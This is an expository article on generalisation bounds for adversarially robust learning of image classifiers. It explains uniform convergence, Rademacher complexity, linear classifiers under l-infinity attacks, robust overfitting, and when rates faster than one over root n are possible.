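# Uniform convergence and algorithm-dependent bounds for adversarially robust learning: why the rate is 1/√n and when it can be faster

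## What is robust generalisation, and what can a bound on it say?

Robust generalisation is the extent to which a model that withstands small adversarial changes to its training inputs also withstands them on new inputs. The subject is part of statistical learning theory, the study of what performance on a finite sample implies about performance on the distribution it came from. The usual example is an image classifier, a neural network that assigns each picture to one of a fixed number of classes. Researchers have known since 2013 that changes too small for a person to notice can make such a network give a wrong answer with high confidence. Training methods now remove much of this weakness on the training pictures but less of it on new ones, and the goal of the theory is to bound the difference.

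Uniform convergence bounds cover every model in a class at once and usually shrink like 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. Algorithm-dependent bounds apply to one training procedure, with a given number of steps, step size and starting point. The common claim that algorithm-dependent bounds give faster rates conflates several quantities that behave differently.

### Robust loss, robust risk and adversarial training

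An example is a pair (x, y), where x is an input made of d numbers, such as pixel values, and y is its label. A loss ℓ(f(x), y) measures how badly the model f does on the example. The adversary may replace x by any x′ in a perturbation set B(x). The most common choice of B(x) is the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, which contains every x′ that differs from x by at most ε in each coordinate. Most of the experiments below use CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes, with ε = 8/255, or 8 of the 255 brightness steps of each colour value. The definitions do not require a ball, and *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Training for Shallow Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Arora, 2024) allows any set, including a finite list of large transformations.

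The robust loss is the largest loss the adversary can cause on one example:

ℓ_rob(f; x, y) = max { ℓ(f(x′), y) : x′ in B(x) }

The robust risk, R(f) = E[ℓ_rob(f; x, y)], is the expected robust loss on new data. The empirical robust risk, R_n(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ_rob(f; xᵢ, yᵢ), is the average robust loss over the training set. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, R(f) is the robust error rate and 1 − R(f) is the robust accuracy.

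Adversarial training is gradient descent on R_n. The difficulty is the maximum inside it, which nobody can compute exactly for a large network at reasonable cost, so an attack approximates it. The standard one is projected gradient descent (PGD). Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, set it out as follows:

1. Start from a random perturbation δ inside the ball.
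2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.
3. Move every coordinate of δ by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss. Only the sign of the gradient counts.
4. Clip any coordinate that has left the interval from −ε to ε, and return to the second step.

Their attack takes ten steps with α = 2/255. Training then updates the network's weights by one gradient step to lower the loss at the perturbed inputs, and repeats the process on the next batch. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer et al., 2024) estimates that a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary training iteration.

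Zhang and colleagues' theory allows for the approximation by assuming an attack whose loss falls short of the true maximum by at most ξ, with ξ = 0 for a perfect attack. Experiments have no such guarantee, and a weak attack overstates robustness. In *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one network keeps 61.87% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ten-step PGD but 54.56% under AutoAttack, a standard bundle of four attacks. Any measured robust risk is therefore specific to the attack used.

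### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

F is a class of models, such as all networks of one architecture whose weights have norm below some limit, and f̂ is the model in F that training returned.

- The uniform deviation is the largest value of |R(f) − R_n(f)| over all f in F. It belongs to the class and the sample, and no algorithm enters it.
- The robust generalisation gap is R(f̂) − R_n(f̂), for the returned model alone.
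- The excess robust risk is R(f̂) minus the lowest robust risk in F.

The gap cannot exceed the uniform deviation, but it can be far smaller. F may contain a network that memorises its training pictures and fails on all others. That network alone makes the uniform deviation large, even if gradient descent never comes near it.

The gap and the excess risk can also differ widely. A classifier that answers "cat" to every picture has a gap close to zero, because it is wrong about 90% of the time on both training and test data, but its excess risk is large. Conversely, a model with 100% robust training accuracy and 70% robust test accuracy has a gap of 30 points, but its excess risk is only one point if the best model in F reaches 71%.

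Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, connect the two with a decomposition. Write f* for the model in F with the lowest robust risk and f̄ for the one with the lowest empirical robust risk. Then

R(f̂) − R(f*) = [R(f̂) − R_n(f̂)] + [R_n(f̂) − R_n(f̄)] + [R_n(f̄) − R_n(f*)] + [R_n(f*) − R(f*)]

The first bracket is the gap. The second is the optimisation error, the amount by which the trained model's risk on the sample exceeds the minimum. The third is never positive, because f̄ minimises R_n, and the fourth averages to zero, because f* does not depend on the sample. The expected excess risk is therefore at most the expected gap plus the expected optimisation error. Stopping training early may reduce the gap but increase the optimisation error, so a bound on either alone does not bound the excess risk.

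Excess risk is also measured relative to the lowest attainable risk, which may be well above zero for robust learning. Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolate from many training runs that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90% however much computing power was used. In their small human study, people also scored about 90% on the attacked images, because roughly a tenth of the images no longer matched their original labels. If that holds up, the lowest attainable robust risk on this benchmark is about 0.1, but several of the fast rates in the literature assume it is close to 0.

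A smooth model that fits its training labels more closely than the noise warrants must have a robust generalisation gap, whichever algorithm trained it. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) gives a short argument for squared loss. Suppose the labels contain noise of variance σ², and the output of f changes by at most L times the distance its input moves. Let s² be the average squared error of f on the unperturbed training set. Moving an input by at most ε raises |f(x) − y| by at most Lε, so the empirical robust risk is at most (s + Lε)². The robust risk is at least σ², because no function predicts the noise in new labels. The gap is therefore at least σ² − (s + Lε)², which is 0.16 when σ² = 0.25, s = 0.2 and Lε = 0.1.

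### What "algorithm-independent" and "worst-case" mean

Zhang and colleagues describe uniform convergence bounds as worst-case and algorithm-independent. The bound that Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, state for the robust loss shows what both words refer to. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set (δ is now a failure probability), every f in F satisfies

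R(f) ≤ R_n(f) + (a term for the richness of F) + 3B √(log(2/δ) / 2n)

where B is the largest value the loss can take. The richness term uses Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the robust losses of the class can line up with random signs.

The bound holds for every f in F at once, so it applies to whichever model training picks. A guarantee for one model fixed in advance would not apply to f̂, because training chooses f̂ for its performance on the same sample that R_n averages over. The bound is algorithm-independent because it holds whether f̂ comes from gradient descent, exhaustive search or a malicious learner who looks for the most misleading network in F. This is also one sense in which it is worst-case.

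The second sense concerns the data. The inequality needs only independent draws from a single distribution and a bounded loss, so it holds whether the classes are cleanly separated or the labels are mostly noise. Some versions adapt a little to the data, because the richness term can be evaluated on the actual sample, but none assumes that the problem is easy. Algorithm-dependent bounds give up the first kind of generality and sometimes the second. The best-known type, stability analysis, measures how much the learned model changes when one training example changes.

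### How large the gap is in practice

Early results drew theorists to this problem. Yin and colleagues cite a ResNet (a common type of image network) that, after PGD adversarial training on CIFAR-10, had about 96% robust accuracy on the training set but only 47% on the test set. This 49-point gap is much wider than those seen in ordinary training.

Recent models look different. Luo and colleagues report the gap as robust training accuracy minus robust test accuracy under ten-step PGD. Their own method, on a WideResNet-28-10, has a robust test accuracy of 61.87% and a gap of 2.86 points, so its robust training accuracy is 64.7%. The seven other methods they trained under the same protocol have gaps between 3.5 and 10.4 points. The method with the widest gap has a robust accuracy of 57.87% on the test set and, by the same arithmetic, 68.2% on the training set.

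The gap has narrowed from 49 points to about 3, but only about a third of that came from better test accuracy, which rose by 15 points. The rest came from models fitting their training set less well, which lowered training accuracy by 31 points. The comparison is rough because the networks and training recipes differ, but it is a good reason not to judge a method by its gap alone.

The strongest of the 98 robust CIFAR-10 models in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) has a still higher robust test accuracy of 75.28%, and the mean is 53.44%. The models come from the public leaderboard RobustBench, which does not record training accuracy, so the generalisation gap cannot be calculated from these figures. The best model of Bartoldson and colleagues, which reaches 74%, was trained on 300 million synthetic images. A bound for n independent draws from the test distribution does not apply directly to images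 from a generator that only approximates that distribution.

The gap also changes during a single training run. Rice and colleagues found that robust test error falls at first, drops sharply when the learning rate first decreases, and then climbs for the rest of training while robust training error keeps falling. They called this robust overfitting. The table gives their lowest and final robust test errors for ℓ∞ attacks.

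| Dataset | ε | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The ImageNet figure is noisy, with a standard deviation of almost nine points over the last five epochs (passes through the training data). On CIFAR-10, the error on unperturbed test pictures fell slightly over the same stretch, from 13.9% to 13.4%, so only robustness got worse. Larger networks did better overall but still overfitted. Stopping early was the most reliable remedy. Holding back 1,000 training pictures to decide when to stop gave a smaller network 46.9% robust test error, compared with 46.7% for the best checkpoint chosen using the test set. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports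 the same pattern on CIFAR-10, more severe at large ε and fairly mild at 2/255.

During robust overfitting, a bound over a fixed class F remains valid but can't be used to identify the better checkpoint. Every checkpoint of the run lies in F, so the uniform deviation is the same at epoch 100 and at epoch 200. As R_n falls, so does the upper limit on R(f̂), even though the true robust risk is rising. A bound that contains the number of steps T might distinguish the better checkpoint from the worse one.

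### What a rate tells you

A rate describes how a bound shrinks as the number of examples n grows while everything else stays fixed. Theorists call 1/√n the slow rate and 1/n, up to logarithms, the fast rate. At n = 10,000, 1/√n is 0.01 and 1/n is 0.0001. Dividing the bound by ten takes a hundred times as much data at the slow rate and ten times as much at the fast rate.

Those numbers leave out the constant, which here includes the dimension d, the network width m, the norms of the weights, the Lipschitz constant L and anything else that does not depend on n. A bound of C/n is smaller than 1/√n only when n exceeds C². If C = 1,000, n must exceed a million, and at n = 10,000 the "fast" bound is 0.1, ten times the slow one. The last term in the inequality of Yin and colleagues, with B = 1 and a 5% chance of failure, is about 0.04 at n = 10,000, and that term does not yet account for the richness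 of the class. For CIFAR-10, 1/√n is about 0.0045, so the old gap of 49 points was more than a hundred times as large, a factor that the exponent of n cannot explain.

An algorithm-dependent bound usually contains the number of steps T and the step size η as well as n. The user may choose T and η as functions of n instead of holding them constant, and the rate then depends on both the bound and the training schedule. The rate also depends on which quantity is bounded. For the same problem, a 1/√n bound on the uniform deviation and a 1/n bound on the excess risk of one algorithm can both be correct.

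## How does uniform convergence bound the robust gap, and where does 1/√n come from?

The proof of Yin and colleagues' inequality has been standard since the early 2000s and hardly changes when an adversary is present. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) gives the general argument in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step.

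Write z = (x, y) for an example, S for the training set, g_f(z) for the robust loss of model f on z, and G for the class of all the functions g_f with f in F. Training picks f̂ from F, so the gap of f̂ cannot exceed

Φ(S) = max over f in F of [R(f) − R_n(f)]

Φ is the uniform deviation without the absolute value, which is enough to bound the risk from above. Because Φ depends on the random training set, the proof first shows that Φ is rarely much larger than its mean, and then bounds the mean.

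### Why the deviation stays close to its mean

Replacing one training example leaves R(f) unchanged, because R(f) does not depend on the sample. R_n(f) is an average of n losses between 0 and B, so it changes by at most B/n. This holds for every f, so Φ also changes by at most B/n.

McDiarmid's inequality converts this limited sensitivity into a probability. If a function of n independent variables changes by at most cᵢ when the i-th variable changes, then

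P(Φ − E[Φ] ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2t² / Σ cᵢ²)

Here every cᵢ is B/n, so the sum of squares is n · (B/n)² = B²/n. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t gives t = B √(log(1/δ) / (2n)). With probability at least 1 − δ, Φ exceeds its mean by at most t.

This is one of the two places where 1/√n enters. If all n examples could move Φ in the same direction at once, it could change by n · B/n = B, regardless of the sample size. Because the examples are independent, their effects mostly cancel. The squared effects add up to B²/n, whose square root is B/√n.

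The adversary doesn't affect the term B √(log(1/δ) / 2n), because the largest of several losses between 0 and B is still between 0 and B. The richness of F doesn't affect it either. The term is the same when F contains a single model, and it reflects the ordinary uncertainty of measuring one fixed model on n fresh examples.

McDiarmid's inequality uses the range of the loss but not its variance. For a fixed model with true robust error p, the robust error measured on n examples has standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/n). At n = 10,000, this is 0.0046 for p = 0.3 but only 0.0003 for p = 0.001, and the inequality gives the same deviation bound in both cases.

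### A second sample and random signs

The mean of Φ is harder to bound because R(f) is an expectation over an unknown distribution. The standard trick, symmetrisation, replaces R(f) with an average over an imaginary second sample z′₁, …, z′ₙ from the same distribution.

1. R(f) is the expected average loss on the second sample. The maximum of an expectation is at most the expectation of the maximum, so E[Φ] ≤ E[max over f of (1/n) Σ (g_f(z′ᵢ) − g_f(zᵢ))].
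2. zᵢ and z′ᵢ are independent draws from one distribution, so swapping them leaves the expectation unchanged. A swap reverses the sign of the i-th difference. It is therefore harmless to multiply each difference by a random sign σᵢ, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability.
3. The maximum of a sum is at most the sum of the maxima. The part with z′ᵢ and the part with zᵢ have the same expectation, so the total is at most twice one of them.

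The result is E[Φ] ≤ 2 Rad_n(G), where

Rad_n(G) = E[max over f of (1/n) Σ σᵢ g_f(zᵢ)]

is the Rademacher complexity of the robust loss class. It measures how well a model chosen after the signs are known can have high losses where the sign is plus and low losses where it is minus. A single fixed model has complexity zero, since its signed losses average out. At the other extreme is a class that contains, for every pattern of signs, a model with loss 1 on the pluses and 0 on the minuses. Its complexity is 1/2, and the bound of twice that is 1, which is no information about an error rate.

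The factor 1/√n also enters through the complexity. For a fixed f, the mean square of Σ σᵢ g_f(zᵢ) is the sum of the squared losses, because each cross term contains σᵢσⱼ and averages to zero. This is at most nB², so the sum is at most of order B√n and the average at most of order B/√n. Similarly, a walker who steps left or right on a coin toss is on average about 80 steps from the start after 10,000 steps.

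The maximum over f makes the sum larger, and how much larger depends on the class. For N models the complexity is at most B √(2 log N / n), so a million models cost a factor of about 5.3. An infinite class needs another way of counting. Let N(u) be the number of functions needed to approximate every member of the class to within u on the sample, and let c be an upper limit on their root-mean-square size there. Sonoda and colleagues also checked Dudley's bound, by which the complexity is at most

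4α + (12/√n) ∫ √(log N(u)) du, with u running from α to c/2

for any α between 0 and c/2. If the integral stays finite as α shrinks to zero, the complexity is of order 1/√n. If log N(u) grows like u^(−k) with k above 2, the best choice of α gives only n^(−1/k). The class of all functions with a given Lipschitz constant on a d-dimensional cube has k = d, which for image data is hopeless. So 1/√n is guaranteed in the concentration term, but in the complexity term it requires a class that is not too rich.

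One more step makes the bound usable. Rad_n(G) is an average over samples that nobody has drawn. Its value on the actual sample, Rad_S(G), also moves by at most B/n when one example changes, so McDiarmid's inequality applies again. The deviation Φ uses up one multiple of the concentration term, and the complexity, which enters with a factor of two, uses up two more. Allowing each event a failure probability of δ/2 gives

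R(f) ≤ R_n(f) + 2 Rad_S(G) + 3B √(log(2/δ) / 2n) for every f in F

Yin and colleagues print an extra factor B in front of the complexity, which the derivation does not need.

Symmetrisation loosens the bound only a little, because a reverse argument, restated in *A Moment-Matching Approach to Testable Learning* (2022), bounds the uniform deviation from below by the same complexity, up to constants and a small correction. If the final bound is far above a trained model's gap, the more likely reasons are that the complexity estimate is loose or that the trained model has a much smaller gap than the worst model in F.

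The inequality also turns a lower limit on the gap into a lower limit on complexity. The smooth model in the earlier noisy-label example had a gap of at least 0.16. More and colleagues compare this kind of lower limit on the gap with the uniform bound for squared loss, whose concentration term is 4 √(log(1/δ) / 2n) because the loss ranges from 0 to 4. At n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, that term is 0.049. If such a model occurs on more than one sample in twenty, the complexity of the robust loss class must be at least 0.055.

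### Linear classifiers under ℓ∞ attack

The adversary affects the bound only through R_n and the complexity of G. How much it adds to the complexity depends on the class. For the class of all functions with Lipschitz constant L, More and colleagues show that the robust squared loss is the larger of two ordinary squared losses, one for the highest value of f within reach of the attack and one for the lowest. These upper and lower envelopes of f also have Lipschitz constant L, so the complexity at most doubles. But this class is so rich that its ordinary complexity is the main obstacle to a good bound. For linear classifiers, a much smaller class, the amount the adversary adds is known almost exactly.

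Let the labels be −1 and +1, and let the classifier predict the sign of ⟨w, x⟩ = Σ wⱼxⱼ. The margin y⟨w, x⟩ is positive when the prediction is right. The loss is φ(y⟨w, x⟩), where φ never increases and has Lipschitz constant L_φ. A convenient choice is the ramp, which is 1 for negative margins, 0 for margins above 1, and a straight line in between. The ramp is never below the 0–1 error, so an upper bound on the robust ramp loss also bounds the robust error rate.

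The adversary adds some δⱼ between −ε and ε to each coordinate, which changes the margin by Σ y wⱼ δⱼ. The coordinates do not interact, so the adversary can treat them one at a time. The most damaging choice is δⱼ = −yε · sign(wⱼ), which lowers the margin by ε|wⱼ|. Added up over the coordinates,

smallest margin = y⟨w, x⟩ − ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ = Σ |wⱼ|. The reduction is the same for every input. It can be large even if each change is small: a weight vector with 784 equal entries of 1/28 has Euclidean norm 1 but ‖w‖₁ = 28, so at ε = 0.1 the adversary takes 2.8 off every margin. A vector with a single entry of 1 also has Euclidean norm 1, and loses only 0.1.

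A contraction inequality deals with φ, which multiplies the complexity by at most L_φ. What remains is the class F̃ of worst-case margins with ‖w‖ₚ ≤ W. In the theorem of Yin and colleagues, F now stands for the linear functions without an attack, q is the number with 1/p + 1/q = 1, and c is a constant between 0 and 1:

max{ Rad_S(F), cεW d^(1/q)/√n } ≤ Rad_S(F̃) ≤ Rad_S(F) + εW d^(1/q)/√n

The upper bound takes two lines. The signed sum of worst-case margins splits into

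Σ σᵢ(yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ − ε‖w‖₁) = ⟨w, Σ σᵢyᵢxᵢ⟩ − ε‖w‖₁ Σ σᵢ

The first part gives the ordinary complexity Rad_S(F), since a random sign times a label is still a random sign. In the second part, ‖w‖₁ is at most W d^(1/q), and Σ σᵢ is the coin-tossing walk again, so its absolute value is at most √n on average. Dividing by n gives the added term.

The reduction does not depend on the input, but it still makes the class richer because its size depends on w. If the signs sum to a negative number, a learner fitting them gains by choosing a large ‖w‖₁. If they sum to a positive number, the learner can at least avoid the loss by choosing w = 0. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020) uses the fact that this gain is available only half the time to halve the added term.

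Their proof of the lower bound uses u = Σ σᵢyᵢxᵢ and v = Σ σᵢ. The robust complexity is 1/n times the mean of max[⟨w, u⟩ − εv‖w‖₁], where the maximum is over w. Reversing every random sign σᵢ and replacing w by −w leaves this mean unchanged but turns the minus into a plus. The average of the minus and plus versions is at least the mean of max⟨w, u⟩, because two separate maxima add up to at least the maximum of the sum. Dividing by n gives the ordinary complexity, so the robust complexity is never smaller than the ordinary one. Reversing the signs without replacing w gives max[−⟨w, u⟩ + εv‖w‖₁]. Averaging this with the plus version cancels u and shows that the robust complexity is also at least εW d^(1/q)/(2√2 · √n).

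The constant c can therefore be 1/(2√2), or about 0.35. The published proof by Yin and colleagues contains an error that doesn't affect the theorem. It derives the lower bound using an equality where only an upper bound holds, because the equality lets coordinates of w take signs that the previous step excluded.

### The bound in numbers

For p = 2 the ordinary complexity is (W/n) E‖Σ σᵢxᵢ‖₂. The cross terms vanish as before, so this is at most WX/√n, where X is the largest Euclidean norm of an input. The example uses W = 1, X = 10, d = 784, ε = 0.1, n = 10,000, B = 1 and a loss with Lipschitz constant 1, such as the ramp loss. The ordinary complexity is at most 10/100 = 0.10, and the adversary adds at most 0.1 × 28/100 = 0.028. The table shows what each part contributes to the bound at 95% confidence. The last column replaces the Euclidean limit on w with ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1 and takes pixel values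 between 0 and 1.

| Part of the bound | ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1, constants of Yin and colleagues | ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1, constants of Awasthi and colleagues | ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1, constants of Yin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the ordinary complexity | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.077 |
| Twice the adversary's addition | 0.056 | 0.028 | 0.002 |
| Concentration term | 0.041 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
| Total | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

So with 95% confidence, the robust test error of every classifier in the Euclidean class is at most its robust training loss plus 0.30. This guarantee is real but weak, and most of the 0.30 is not due to the attack, since the total would still be 0.24 without an adversary.

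All three parts shrink like 1/√n, so the total is about 29.7/√n. Reducing it to 0.05 takes about 350,000 examples, and reducing it to 0.01 takes about 8.8 million. Theorists often state this slow rate as a sample size proportional to 1/τ² for a target accuracy τ.

*Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees* (Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos, 2024) derives such a sample size for linear classifiers and finds the same order with and without an adversary. It replaces the robust loss with a surrogate computed on the unperturbed input. The surrogate is zero only if the margin is at least twice the largest reduction an attack could cause. The complexity term is then that of the ordinary class, and the attack affects the training loss instead. A classifier with a large ‖w‖₁ will still have a higher training loss, because few of its training margins will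 be wide enough.

### Where the dimension comes from, and how an ℓ₁ limit removes it

The added term contains √d when the constraint on w is Euclidean, but if the constraint is ‖w‖₁ ≤ W, then p = 1 and q = ∞, so d^(1/q) = 1 and the term is εW/√n in any dimension. This is because the adversary reduces the margin by ε‖w‖₁, which the constraint bounds directly. The bound on the ordinary complexity still depends on d. For this class, it is (W/√n) √(2 log 2d) when no input coordinate exceeds 1 in absolute value. At d = 784, √(2 log 2d) is about 3.8, compared with 28 for √d.

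But the ℓ₁ class is smaller. It excludes the vector with 784 equal entries of 1/28 unless W rises to 28. The adversary's addition would then be 0.028, as in the Euclidean class, and the ordinary complexity would be more than ten times as large as before. An ℓ₁ limit helps if some classifier that relies on a few pixels is nearly as good as the best one overall. If the evidence is spread thinly over the whole picture, the limit lowers the gap but raises the training loss.

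Awasthi and colleagues extend the theorem to attacks bounded in any ℓᵣ norm and show that robustness does not always add a dependence on dimension. The factor d^(1/q) becomes the larger of 1 and d^(1 − 1/r − 1/p), which equals 1 whenever 1/r + 1/p ≥ 1, for instance for a Euclidean attack on a class bounded in Euclidean norm. The √d partly reflects the norm used to measure the attack. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 in 784 dimensions has corners at a Euclidean distance of 2.8 from its centre, and a Euclidean attack of radius 2.8 adds the same amount to their upper bound, 0.014, as the ℓ∞ attack of radius 0.1.

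The comparison with the ordinary complexity also depends on how the inputs are scaled. For p = 2, the ratio of the adversary's added term to the ordinary term is at most ε√d/X at every n, which is 0.28 in the example. This bound grows like √d if X stays fixed as d grows, but it stays constant if an image gains pixels as bright as the old ones, because X then also grows like √d.

These results suggest penalising the norm dual to the attack, which is ℓ₁ for an ℓ∞ attack. A bound alone is weak evidence for choosing a penalty, since the class with the smaller bound may contain worse classifiers. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (2024) compares the robust errors directly, using exact formulas for linear models in the limit where dimension and sample size grow in proportion. The dual norm is often the best penalty, but the best choice changes smoothly from ℓ₂ to ℓ₁ as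 ε grows, so the ordinary ℓ₂ penalty may still be better for a weak attack.

### The MNIST experiments

Yin and colleagues tested two predictions on MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. They trained linear classifiers for the ten digits on only 1,000 randomly chosen images, to make the gap easy to see. They minimized the average robust loss plus λ times the ℓ₁ norm of the weights. The worst perturbation for a linear model has a formula, so the attack was exact.

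For each pair of ε and λ, they trained ten times, each time on a new sample of 1,000 images. The gap fell as λ rose. They then trained a four-layer network with two convolutional layers on the full MNIST training set under PGD attack. A larger λ again went with a smaller gap, though a smaller gap alone does not mean a lower robust test error.

The other experiment varied the dimension d, with λ = 0. It used the original pictures (d = 784), a smaller version (d = 196) and a larger one (d = 3,136). The smaller version replaces each 2 × 2 patch with one pixel whose value is the patch's Euclidean norm. The larger version replaces each pixel of value a with four pixels of value a/2. Both operations preserve the Euclidean norm of every picture, so the ordinary complexity bound is the same for all three versions. The theorem's added term is proportional to √d, which is 14, 28 and 56, so it doubles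 at each step. At ε = 0.1, W = 1 and n = 1,000, it would be 0.044, 0.089 and 0.177. The measured gap also grew with the dimension.

But the large pictures contain no information that the originals lack. Replacing each weight wⱼ with four weights of wⱼ/2 turns a linear classifier for the originals into one for the large pictures. This keeps the unattacked margins and the Euclidean norm the same but doubles ‖w‖₁. Spreading the weight unevenly within a patch never helps against the attack, so training on the large pictures at radius ε is equivalent to training on the originals at radius 2ε. The experiment confirms that the gap grows with the strength of the attack relative to the brightness of a pixel, but it can't separate this from an effect of dimension itself.

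The agreement is only in direction. For K classes and a required margin γ, the bound of Yin and colleagues contains the added term (2WK/γ) · ε√K √d/√n. With ten classes, W = γ = 1, and the other values from the numerical example, this term is about 1.8 even at n = 10,000, although an error rate can't exceed 1.

Less is settled for nonlinear models. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) bounds the difference between robust and ordinary Rademacher complexity by how fast the loss can grow as the input moves. In a classification experiment, it finds that this difference does not grow sharply with the network's depth or width or the dimension of the data. The linear case is consistent with this bound, because ‖w‖₁ is the fastest rate at which ⟨w, x⟩ can change when every coordinate may move by the same amount. The dimension then matters only to the extent that it can increase that rate.

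## Is 1/√n a limit of the method or of the problem?

Every term in the bounds above shrinks like 1/√n. No proof can improve this rate for the uniform deviation. The excess robust risk also shrinks no faster than 1/√n on the hardest distributions, whatever the algorithm, but on easier ones, applying the same tools to only part of the class gives rates as fast as 1/n.

### The uniform deviation cannot shrink faster

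One model is enough to show this. If f is fixed before the data are drawn and its robust loss has variance σ², then R_n(f) differs from R(f) by more than σ/√n about one time in three. The uniform deviation is at least as large as this difference. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) reports the CIFAR-10 network with 47% robust test accuracy mentioned earlier. For such a classifier σ = √(0.47 × 0.53), or about 0.5, so the typical deviation on 10,000 examples is 0.005.

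Uniform convergence over linear classifiers can be no faster than 1/√n even when one of them is robustly right on every input. Rotating that classifier's weight vector until it points the opposite way gives a classifier that is always wrong. If the inputs have a density, the robust error rises continuously from 0 to 1 during the rotation, so some classifier along the way has robust error 1/2. Its robust error on a sample of n inputs differs from 1/2 by about 0.5/√n.

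For richer classes the deviation can be much larger, and symmetrisation run backwards gives a lower limit. Let D be the uniform deviation.

1. Attach random signs to the centred losses g_f(zᵢ) − R(f). R(f) is the mean of g_f(z′ᵢ) over a second sample, so replacing R(f) with g_f(z′ᵢ) can only raise the expected maximum of the absolute signed average.
2. Swapping zᵢ and z′ᵢ changes nothing on average, so the signs can go. What remains is the largest difference between two empirical risks. Each lies within its own uniform deviation of R(f), so the expected value is at most 2E[D].
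3. Undoing the centring costs at most B times the average of |Σ σᵢ|/n, which is at most B/√n.

Together these steps give

E[D] ≥ ½ Rad_n(G) − B/(2√n)

If the robust loss class had complexity 0.10 at n = 10,000, with B = 1, the expected uniform deviation would be at least 0.045, and by the earlier argument the expected one-sided deviation would be at most 0.20. A better proof could tighten the upper bound by a factor of about four, but it could not improve the exponent of n.

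### A lower bound for every algorithm

A learner might have a small excess risk even when the uniform deviation is large. We can rule this out on some distributions if F can robustly fit every labelling of some set of v points. This means that for each of the 2^v labellings, some model in F gives every point its assigned label throughout that point's perturbation set. Without an attack, the largest such v is the VC dimension of F, the standard measure of richness for classifiers.

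Suppose the distribution picks one of the v points at random and gives it a noisy label, which equals that point's hidden preferred label with probability 1/2 + γ for a small γ. The best model in F gives every point its preferred label and has robust risk 1/2 − γ. The learner sees each point about n/v times and has to infer its preferred label from those noisy labels.

With v = 100, n = 10,000 and γ = 0.05, each point appears about 100 times, and its preferred label turns up 55 times on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The majority label is wrong about 16% of the time. Each wrong guess adds 10 percentage points of error at that point, so the average excess risk is 1.6 points. If the preferred labels are random, no algorithm can do better than choosing the majority label. In general, setting γ = ½√(v/n) gives a lower bound of about 0.16 √(v/n) on the excess risk. Learning theorists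 call this the agnostic case, because no model in the class has to be perfect.

Uniform convergence gives an upper bound of the same order. In Montasser (2023), *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, a sample size of order (v + log(1/δ))/τ² keeps the uniform deviation of the robust 0–1 loss below τ, where v is now the VC dimension of the robust loss class. It is at least the number of points that F can robustly fit, and when the two are equal, the bounds match up to constants.

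If the adversary has only M options per input, v is at most of order v₀ log M, where v₀ is the VC dimension of F. This is because the robust losses on m examples depend only on the predictions at mM points, which can form at most about (mM)^v₀ patterns, far fewer than 2^m once m is large. The bound fails for perturbation balls, where v can be infinite even when v₀ is 1.

This problem does not arise for linear classifiers under an ℓ∞ attack, because the worst-case margin y⟨w, x⟩ − ε‖w‖₁ is a linear function of the features (yx, −ε), with weights (w, ‖w‖₁). The robust loss class therefore has VC dimension at most d + 1, compared with d without an attack.

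The lower bound depends on shrinking γ like 1/√n, which makes the problem harder as n grows. Suppose γ stays at 0.05 and n rises to 100,000. Each point then appears about 1,000 times, the majority is wrong less than once in a thousand, and the excess risk falls from 1.6 points to under 0.01. The formula 0.16 √(v/n) would give 0.5 points. So for a fixed distribution the excess risk can fall much faster than 1/√n.

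### When some model is nearly perfect

The simplest way to get a faster rate is to assume that some model in F has zero robust risk, which is called the realisable case. According to van Erven, Grünwald and colleagues (2015), in *Fast Rates in Statistical and Online Learning*, Vapnik and Chervonenkis already had a slow bound for the general case and a fast one for the realisable case in 1974, so fast rates are about as old as uniform convergence.

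A model with robust error p classifies all n training examples robustly with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). Among N models, the probability that at least one has robust error above p and still classifies the whole sample robustly is at most N e^(−pn). Setting this bound equal to δ gives p = log(N/δ)/n. With a million models, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, every model that classifies the whole sample robustly has robust error below 0.0017, with probability at least 95%. The ordinary uniform bound for the same class is √(log(N/δ)/(2n)), or 0.029.

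The result extends to models with some training error. A 0–1 loss with mean R(f) has variance at most R(f), and a Chernoff bound uses this to give R(f) ≤ R_n(f) + √(2R(f) log(N/δ)/n). Solving for R(f),

R(f) ≤ R_n(f) + √(2R_n(f) log(N/δ)/n) + 2 log(N/δ)/n

for every f at once. Bounds of this form are called relative deviation bounds. The table compares their slack with that of the ordinary bound for the same million models.

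| Robust training error | Slack, ordinary uniform bound | Slack, relative deviation bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.029 | 0.003 |
| 0.01 | 0.029 | 0.009 |
| 0.1 | 0.029 | 0.022 |
| 0.5 | 0.029 | 0.044 |

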